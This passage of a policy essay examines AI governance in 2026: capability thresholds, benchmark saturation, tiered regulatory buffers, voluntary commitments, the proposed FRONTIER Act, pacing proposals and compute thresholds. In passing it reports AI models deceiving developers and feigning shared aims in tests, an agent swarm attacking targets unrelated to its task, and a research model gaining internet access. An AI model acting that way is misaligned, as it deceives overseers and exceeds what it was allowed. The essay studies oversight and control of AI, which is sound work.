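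This is better than self-assessment alone, because readers learned that the conclusion and the evidence for it deserved different levels of confidence. But METR could not require Anthropic to address the gap.

### Would earlier commitments already have fired?

Some critics argue that AI has already passed the thresholds people would have chosen a few years ago. They imagine a commitment written in 2020 that would have paused development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since reported this behaviour, so the critics want companies to act as if they had signed such a commitment.

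The argument points to a real danger that people will grow used to each new ability and move the threshold just before AI reaches it. But it relies on conditions chosen in hindsight. Someone choosing them in 2020 might also have included conditions that AI has not met, or required evidence of serious harm in addition to a single instance of deception in a laboratory.

Anthropic's abandoned research threshold is better evidence because the company wrote it in advance. No model clearly crossed the threshold, but Anthropic removed it when the company could no longer confidently rule out that one had. A government that relies on a company's thresholds should therefore ask who can change them, and whether a change can take effect while a model is close to crossing one.

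### Claude Mythos: a restriction that no threshold required

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The four thresholds in the company's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy had removed earlier references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category.

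Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its safety documentation. The policy gives less weight than before to fixed thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. The decision to restrict the model is a point in favour of that flexibility, since a company that followed its thresholds literally could have released it.

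It is less certain how dangerous the model was. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. This matters to defenders because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. A jump of seven months also implies that other developers might soon catch up, so the restriction could give defenders only limited time.

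In June Anthropic released an even more capable model in two versions. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model with those safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. Offering different levels of access lets a company respond to an uncertain danger without choosing between a full release and none. But nothing required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and a competitor with the same test results could have chosen not to restrict its model.

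A restriction on release also doesn't cover how the company uses a model internally. By August, Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

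### Indicators that expire

A capability test is useful only while models score between the bottom and the top. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed indicators for officials to monitor, including performance on ARC-AGI-2 (unfamiliar visual puzzles) and FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems). They described leading models as "well below expert level" on both.

The study's description of ARC-AGI-2 was already doubtful, because elsewhere it reported scores from February 20 of roughly 85% for one Google model and 70% for Claude Opus 4.6. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics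 has fallen!* (2026).

The tier therefore lasted 14 months. If a legislature takes 24 months to pass a law that names this test, the law could be obsolete before it takes effect. Older tests lasted longer. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, the best model scored 43% in 2020, while human experts scored about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later models have scored so close together that the test hardly distinguishes them.

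A high score can also overstate a system's ability. Once companies treat a test as a target, it stops measuring the broader ability it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the questions in training. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only later. A regulator that used such a test as a trigger would need to control who could see the questions.

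Losing a test matters most when it was the main evidence that a model was safe. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by August 2026, according to the commentary on its risk report, and it kept its "low" rating for that risk with less conviction. Anthropic again rated the risk as low in a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, which it described as well below its human researchers, and said that METR's testing was consistent with this. The rating may be correct, but it now depends more on expert opinion and less on scores that an outsider could check.

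Sarma and colleagues recommend continually developing new tests, some with fresh questions every month and others that the evaluators keep secret. A law could follow this advice by naming the dangerous ability and requiring an agency to choose and replace the tests. The agency would need to start on a replacement early, perhaps when the best model scores 50% on the current test, because that test may stop working within a year.

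### Automatic triggers or regular reassessment

These problems support Sarma and colleagues' preference for regular reassessment over thresholds that trigger a response automatically. Officials find it hard to specify a threshold beforehand, experts dispute its significance when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's experience confirms all three points.

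Their observation that earlier milestones did little to change policy is weaker evidence against tripwires. Hardly any of those milestones had a response attached, so they show only how little happens when nobody has committed to act. In a reassessment, officials can easily note a worrying result and agree to look again next year. The pressure to carry on is strongest when a model becomes valuable, which is the reason to commit to a response beforehand.

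Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are the best evidence in favor of commitments tied to capability thresholds. The company says its policy led it to develop better classifiers, and it applied them though it was unsure whether its model had passed the threshold. The safeguards were affordable, and one company could build them alone. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which would have cost far more to keep and depended on what competitors did.

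Governments could use automatic triggers for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or tighter security. For expensive measures, officials could instead be required to decide by a deadline whether to act, so that they keep their discretion but can't postpone the decision indefinitely. For example, a regulator might have 30 days to impose a restriction or publish its reasons for not doing so. If it did neither, a temporary restriction would apply.

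The burden of proof could also shift to developers as tests become less informative. If a developer can no longer show that its model is below a threshold, the safeguards for that threshold would apply, even if nobody can show that the model is above it. This would cause more false alarms, but it would also give developers a stronger incentive to fund good new tests.

### Requirements that rise by degrees

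With any single threshold, models just below and just above it face very different requirements. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes requirements that rise with a model's potential to do damage. The idea comes from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Macro-prudential rules deal with dangers that build up across a whole industry, such as many banks depending on the same kind of loan.

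The proposal covers models that AI companies use internally for research, testing and production, which are often their most capable ones. It estimates each model's exposure, meaning roughly how much damage the model could do if it behaved badly, as

exposure = *C* × *A* × *R*.

*C* is the effective computing power used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy, from 0 for a model that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. *R* is its reach, scaled the same way, with 1 for the most widely deployed model.

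Mehta gives the example of an invented "Model X", trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a system that feeds into the company's products. With *A* at 0.70 and *R* at 0.15, its exposure is 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed too little for the regulator to be sure of either value, so the regulator uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 and 0.25. This doubles the exposure to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and moves the model into the strictest tier.

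| Measure | Model X | Illustrative limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exposure, cautious estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Weighted hours of safety testing | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

The testing figure discounts hours by testers who lack independence or full access. Model X has had 1,680 hours of testing. The company's own staff did 1,200 of them, and each staff hour counts as only 0.3 hours. The robustness score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, and Model X becomes less reliable during long tasks. The company would have to isolate the model further, cut its connection to the product system until an independent audit, stop adding users or tools, and pay for more outside evaluation.

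Mehta attributes the stricter tier to the company's partial disclosure, especially about the tools the model can use. But proving the model's reach seems to help the company more than proving its autonomy. If the company proved that autonomy was 0.70 but left reach uncertain, the cautious estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just inside the strictest tier. If it instead proved that reach was 0.15, the estimate would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and the model would leave the tier. A company can use a formula like this to find out which disclosure would help it most.

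### Buffers that tighten during a surge

The requirements, which Mehta calls buffers, would also depend on how fast the whole industry was advancing. A "Capability Surge Index" would track how quickly total exposure was growing at the most important AI companies, along with their progress on tests of autonomous work and any dangerous-capability thresholds they crossed. The regulator would demand more testing or slower deployment during a surge and relax these demands when progress slowed. It would have to respond publicly to the index, but could choose a different level from the one based on the index if it gave reasons.

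Suppose the regulator raised the minimum from 1,000 weighted hours to 1,500 during a surge. Model X would be 912 weighted hours short instead of 412. In Mehta's example, an hour of work by hired outside testers counts as 0.49 weighted hours, so the company would need about 1,860 more hours from them instead of 840. The extra work would slow every company covered by the rule, which would reduce the disadvantage a company faces when it alone is careful.

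Because the index is based on recent growth, it could lag behind a sudden jump. Mehta proposes measuring growth over weeks or a few quarters, and tightening the controls at once after a dangerous test result. Gradual buffers therefore still need tripwires, and the tests behind those tripwires can still become outdated.

The exposure formula is also weak at tracking surges because it measures autonomy and reach against the leading system of the day. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their scores would stay the same. An older model's score would fall as the leaders improved, even though the model had become no safer. Mehta presents the moving scale as an advantage, and it may be one for comparing companies, but a fixed scale would be better for detecting a rise in danger across the industry.

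Companies could also game the measures. Banks have chosen favourable assumptions to make their assets look less risky, and the Basel rules now limit how much they can gain by doing so. Mehta proposes outside audits, penalties for false reporting and standard tables for assigning the factors. A government could use the reporting system to watch or coerce AI companies, so Mehta would also limit how officials can use the data and make the scheme expire unless legislators renew it.

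Mehta acknowledges that the banking comparison has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. Investors continually reassess a bank's risk through market prices. A central bank can also lend to a bank in an emergency, but money could not stop a dangerous AI system from spreading. The American agencies that would run the scheme also have no power to require the reports, so the scheme would have to begin as a voluntary pilot.

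All the limits in the example are placeholders. Mehta plans to calibrate them through simulated incidents, such as an attempt to steal a model, and to measure how quickly companies and officials respond. These exercises could show whether warnings reach the right people, but not whether 5 × 10²⁵ is the right threshold for the strictest tier.

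## Moving from voluntary commitments to binding rules

Mehta's scheme would have to begin as a voluntary pilot, and most AI rules have started that way. Regulators in other industries also often try cooperation before force. The law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the standard account of this approach in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

### The enforcement pyramid

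Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options in a pyramid. At the base, officials try to persuade a company to comply. If it refuses, they send a warning, then seek fines, then prosecute, and at the top they take away its licence. They move back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end at the base because the company knows what could follow. The regulator starts with persuasion because punishing first antagonises companies that meant to comply, and it keeps the penalties available because unscrupulous companies take advantage of a regulator that never punishes.

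A second pyramid covers whole industries and begins with self-regulation. If that fails, companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. If that also fails, the state writes the rules. California's SB 53, the disclosure law described earlier, is close to the middle level because each large developer writes its own safety framework and the state can fine it for violations.

Parts of this approach suit AI well. A handful of companies build frontier models and release new ones every few months, so officials deal with the same people repeatedly and can remember who cooperated. The companies also know far more about their models than any agency does, and are more likely to share what they know if officials don't punish every admission.

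A regulator that begins with persuasion accepts that some companies will break the rules before it turns to penalties. That is tolerable for restaurant hygiene, but not for a lapse that lets thieves copy a dangerous model's weights, because no later penalty can undo the theft. Aviation authorities instead require a certificate before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, however cooperative the manufacturer has been.

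The pyramid also ties escalation to a company's conduct, while most proposals for AI tie it to what the technology can do. Officials who followed the pyramid would leave an open, careful and cooperative company at the base, even if it built a model that would help terrorists.

Persuasion also depends on a credible threat. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model before finishing a required test, and officials have a 10% chance of finding out. A fine would deter the company only if it exceeded $1 billion. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The European Union (EU) can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which exceeds $1 billion once revenue passes about $33 billion. Bad publicity adds to either penalty. The harshest sanction, withdrawing a leading model, would also hurt the businesses and government offices that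 use it, so a company may doubt that officials would impose it.

### How far governments have climbed

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test models before release and share information about risks. The Biden administration presented the promises as an interim step before legislation. That October, an executive order required developers to report safety tests of the largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

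In 2024, California tried to introduce several binding rules at once with its bill SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and placed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from industry, then asked a group of academics for advice.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trust but verify" approach, which means requiring companies to publish more about their models, protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and collecting reports of harm after release. It does not endorse any bill. It would also let governments act on evidence other than observed harm, including modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, partly because the science of testing AI is still immature.

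Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. It relied on disclosure because outsiders lacked the information to design anything stricter. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces what happened to the "verify" half. In July 2025, California legislators added a requirement to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026.

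CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The first binding rules therefore required roughly what the more careful companies already did. Making those practices mandatory still mattered, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice at any time.

The federal government resisted even these laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration's attitude shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. Officials considered making companies prove that such models were safe before release, but the June executive order only invited companies to give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, now has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI,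 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The administration imposed a binding rule once that month, on June 12, when it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos or Claude Fable. The government went from a voluntary scheme to a sweeping ban within days, with no intermediate step, because it already had the power to impose export controls but not to require safety testing.

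In September, the heads of several leading companies asked for regulation, but *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) found Trump and Congress in no hurry to provide it. On September 29, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as the companies pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves.

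| Measure | What it asks of developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Law since September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus outside audits | Approved in 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Early government access to models | Voluntary |
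| White House accord | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure, audits, incident reports, obedience to emergency orders | Introduced in July 2026, not passed |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, secure models, report incidents | Duties began in August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The EU went furthest towards binding rules with its AI Act, before most of the dangers had appeared. The Act covers more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and breaches of fundamental rights. Companies may sign a code of practice that explains how to meet the Act's requirements. But the Act does not generally require third-party evaluation, so Illinois is stricter on that point.

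### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish information about the model and report incidents. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and an annual independent audit, and the very largest, about five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

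The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders restricting a model's development, release or internal use by the company, after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge the order at an expedited hearing, where the government would have to prove its case. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

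The bill creates no licence and no general duty to pass a safety test, so officials would have few options between a report and an emergency order. The verification organisations would have to refer imminent dangers to the Secretary within 72 hours, but they would cover only about five companies, and the Secretary could decline to act on what they reported. The bill also provides no money for the office that would run the system.

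In exchange, the bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, including the laws in California, New York and Illinois. If a court later struck down the federal disclosure duties, nothing in the bill ensures that the state laws would come back into force.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. It will lapse if it has not passed by the time the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control both houses from that month, as Parekh notes, so sponsors could reintroduce it under a different majority.

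### Amodei's case for climbing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the fullest argument for moving up step by step, in three essays published between June and November 2026. It has five premises:

1. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the most serious risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers.
2. Disclosure would let outsiders see the risks as they emerged, and lawmakers could then use that evidence to write narrow rules.
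3. By June 2026 the risks were clear, so governments should require testing and have the power to block dangerous models.
4. AI now speeds up its own development, and safety work can't keep up unless companies slow down.
5. No company can slow the industry by itself, so the limits have to be law.

The first three come from Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It cites the Collingridge dilemma as a reason for having asked only for disclosure at first. It now compares AI to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are valuable products that can kill many people if companies make them badly.

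The first premise is plausible, though Anthropic was already considering biological weapons and loss of control in 2023. It lacked a good way to test for them then, and its ambiguous results on biological risk suggest that it still lacks one. Mandatory testing has therefore become easier to justify, even though many tests are now less informative.

The second premise has little support so far. The two events that did most to change minds in 2026 were the restriction of Mythos and the breach at Hugging Face, and nobody learned of either through a mandatory incident report. Disclosure laws may still prove useful, but they have not yet produced the evidence that was meant to justify the next step.

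In June, Amodei thought that stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if AI came to resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, but warned against getting ahead of the evidence. Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since the summer. The other was the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

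This estimate is one executive's judgment, and the essay gives no calculation to support it. The evidence that AI research is accelerating is also mixed, since METR's estimate for Anthropic supports a different conclusion from Google DeepMind's report on itself.

Amodei argues, more convincingly, that calls to pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world, deceive people or carry out attacks. Researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying those models. Today's models do all of these things in tests, so one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on safety. A law that only slowed development would not guarantee that they did.

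The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns the argument into an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build AI, and broader control over the pace of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes its proposals that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that obeys them should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care.

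In a memo published the same day, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, one on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence. Companies would share these limits and have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Unlike a speed limit, which needs only dates, this plan would need agreed capability thresholds, with all the difficulties those bring.

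### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself, would delay a company's work by less than their full length, because the company could keep working with its older model while it waited.

Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the older model's help. If the new model does the same work twice as fast, the company could finish in 60 days without a waiting period. With a 14-day wait, the company works at the old speed for 14 days and has 106 days of work left. The new model finishes that in 53 days, for a total of 67. The table gives the number of days in each case.

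| Speed of the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same as the older model | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Twice as fast | 60 | 67 | 105 |
| Ten times as fast | 12 | 25 | 93 |

The wait does not slow AI research if AI contributes little to it, and slows it most when progress is about to run away. Because this adjustment happens automatically, officials would not have to decide whether an explosion in AI progress had begun. The length of the wait matters a great deal, though. If AI became so fast that almost all the time went on waiting, a company could still build about 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, but only four with a 90-day one.

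How well the rule works depends on how it defines a new model. A company could update an old model in many small steps, none of which counted as new, or let researchers use the restricted model for "testing" that also advanced their research. Someone inside the company would have to check for both.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. VandeHei and Allen report the argument that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while a business that builds many small custom models cannot.

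The reply to Sacks is that the rules would not apply to most such businesses. The proposed testing rules summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover only developers that train very large models and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them in practice. They may be right when a start-up adapts someone else's large model. If the law counted the computing power used to train the original, a small firm could be classed as a frontier developer after making a minor change. The European Commission's guidelines deal with this by normally treating a company as the new provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. An American law would need a similar rule to answer Sacks properly.

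Exempting small models is also risky, because people can download some of them and remove their safeguards. A government that took this risk seriously would regulate more of Sacks's custom models, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

Other critics want regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects Trump's view that no rules are needed and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and the leading company has the most to gain if a slowdown keeps every company in its current position.

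A leaked bill suggests that capture can also work in the other direction. In October *Politico* published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates reacted angrily, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

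Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that would overburden its rivals, while Hashim says the rules it wants for itself are too weak. Both could be right about different provisions. Neither accusation shows that a particular rule is bad, so lawmakers still have to ask what each rule would prevent and who would pay for it. None of the federal proposals goes as far as Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture, which was to give public-interest groups the same information as the regulator, a place in negotiations and the right to take companies to court.

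### The case against broad power

A government that can block a model can use that power against a company it dislikes, or to favour one that supports it. Officials may also lack the knowledge to use the power well. Amodei accepts both points, and would limit the power to four named risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The June export directive suggests that the government has power over AI even without such laws, though their opponents sometimes write as if it didn't. The administration shut foreigners out of two leading models without any AI statute to define the danger or limit how long the order lasted. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency power the only federal route to restricting a model because of catastrophic risk, so it would take some discretion from the president as well as give some to the Secretary.

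This argument supports a narrow, well-drafted power more than it supports control over the pace of the whole industry, because industry-wide control can't be confined to one company or one danger. Slower progress would also postpone benefits, such as new medicines, that are much larger than those lost by holding back a single model. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a report in the conservative *National Review*, describes the reception of the November plan outside Anthropic as chilly.

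### What companies did without a law

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter was unusual because its signatories were asking for limits on their own employers. They asked for the tools to be developed but did not commit anyone to slow down.

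OpenAI slowed down twice soon afterwards. It announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

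Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with them by then, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). These decisions are evidence that companies will accept some delay for safety without a law, but they followed specific problems at those companies and lasted for weeks.

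Both companies also allow outside scrutiny. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

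An embedded evaluator can observe things that testing before release cannot reveal, such as how a company trains its models and whether it keeps to its own waiting period. This makes promises about pace checkable for the first time. But an embedded evaluator needs the company's permission, whereas a bank examiner works for the government and does not need the bank's consent. Either AI company could decline to renew its evaluators' access, so an evaluator that wants to stay has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

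### Why one company's restraint may not last

Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei recommends for everyone, a clear sign of the pressure on a company that acts alone. BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap to the need to keep pace with competitors and satisfy investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public 11 days before it announced the wait. The company says it may lengthen the wait.

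A company can reasonably refuse to wait 90 days on its own and still sincerely support a law that makes every company wait. A company that waits alone may lose ground without slowing frontier AI development much, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to pause. A law that applied to all of them would leave each in roughly its present position.

Competitors also can't easily settle the matter among themselves. An agreement to delay products looks much like the collusion that antitrust law forbids, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help. Even with permission, each company would need to trust the others. During an earlier round of calls for a pause, Scientific American quoted one doubter who said that Elon Musk "would never slow down". Musk supported the general direction of the September proposals, but that didn't commit him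 to anything.

By early December, eleven weeks after those proposals, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. They also cited reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Under present law, American companies can mostly decide for themselves how to respond to such concerns.

### Compute thresholds

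Every rule of this kind has to specify which models it covers, and most do so by setting a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers know this number before training begins, and outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. The threshold also excludes almost all small companies, because training above it is very expensive.

| Rule | Computing threshold | Other conditions |
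|---|---:|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for larger companies |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | Also over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Officials can also designate smaller models |

The figure of 10²⁶ was a guess about the future when the Biden administration used it in 2023. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less computing power than that. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outside estimates of the computing power used to train them had usually been too high.

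A threshold of 10²⁶ can therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. A company that has trained one larger model may still have to publish a safety framework, but duties that apply model by model could leave out the models that matter most. The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse over time, because it would not let officials lower its threshold. A threshold of 10²⁵ is less likely to miss such models, though we can't tell from Kaplan's statement how far below 10²⁶ they were.

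Any fixed compute threshold will become less effective as training becomes more efficient. At the slowest rate of improvement that Barnett cites, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and at the fastest rate in about seven months. After that, a developer could reach that capability without meeting either threshold.

Kaplan's statement also casts doubt on outsiders' ability to check whether a company has crossed the threshold. If independent estimates were consistently too high, a regulator could not rely on them to find a company that had crossed it without reporting it, and would need access to the company's own records.

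Bommasani and colleagues anticipated much of this. They describe thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a measure. They also want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as update the number. Spending on AI research may work better than a count of operations for finding companies that can afford an audit. A threshold meant to find dangerous models should depend on what models can do. The number of users could help identify models that need monitoring for widespread, low-level harm.

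How a law combines its thresholds matters as much as where it sets them. Anthropic's framework covers a company only if it exceeds both the computing threshold and one of the financial ones. This protects small firms but would miss a start-up that trained a dangerous model on a modest budget. A law could instead use the computing threshold as a first filter and let an agency add any model that matched a covered model's abilities. The EU already has such a power. The drawback is that a developer might not know in advance that its model would be covered.

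### Do crises produce good rules?

Congress may do nothing until something goes badly wrong. American drug law developed partly in this way. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people because its maker had dissolved the drug in a poison and no law required a safety test. Congress passed a law requiring such tests the following year. The bill had been before Congress since 1933, so reformers already had a draft when the public began to pay attention.

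A crisis can also help pass rules that were written to address a different problem. In the early 1960s the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, few of them in the United States, where an official named Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. Congress responded in 1962 with a law best known for requiring companies to prove that their drugs work, an idea that came from an earlier Senate inquiry into the drug industry. The requirement turned out to be valuable, but it would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

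Rules made in haste can create new dangers. After the *Titanic* sank with too few lifeboats, new rules pushed shipowners to carry more, but legislators did not check how the extra equipment would affect other kinds of ships. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland*, which was already unstable and had just taken on extra lifeboats and rafts, rolled over at its dock in Chicago and killed 844 people. The historian George Hilton blames the added weight.

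Smaller crises can be more useful because they can prompt a change in the law while there is still time for it to help. In 2015 an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people in South Korea and exposed how slowly laboratories obtained tests. The country then changed its law to allow emergency approval of new tests. In 2020 officials used this power to approve a coronavirus test about two weeks after the country's first case.

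These cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember disasters that led to famous laws than those that led to nothing. Still, they suggest that the quality of a rule depends heavily on work done before the crisis. The FRONTIER Act fits this pattern. Its sponsors could introduce it two days after OpenAI's disclosure because they had published a longer draft seven weeks earlier, and they had time to tighten the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

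Passing whatever draft is ready is risky, though. Hashim fears that a weak federal law could use up the current willingness to act and delay a stronger one. Requiring the law to expire or be reviewed after two or three years would reduce that danger and give opponents a chance to remove rules that had proved useless.

A good rule also depends on someone finding out what went wrong. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents but would not let the agency receiving the reports demand documents or testimony. The United States tried a similar arrangement for cyberattacks in 2022, when it set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes, but it could not compel evidence and was not established by statute. In January 2025 the administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating how Chinese hackers had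 got into American telephone networks.
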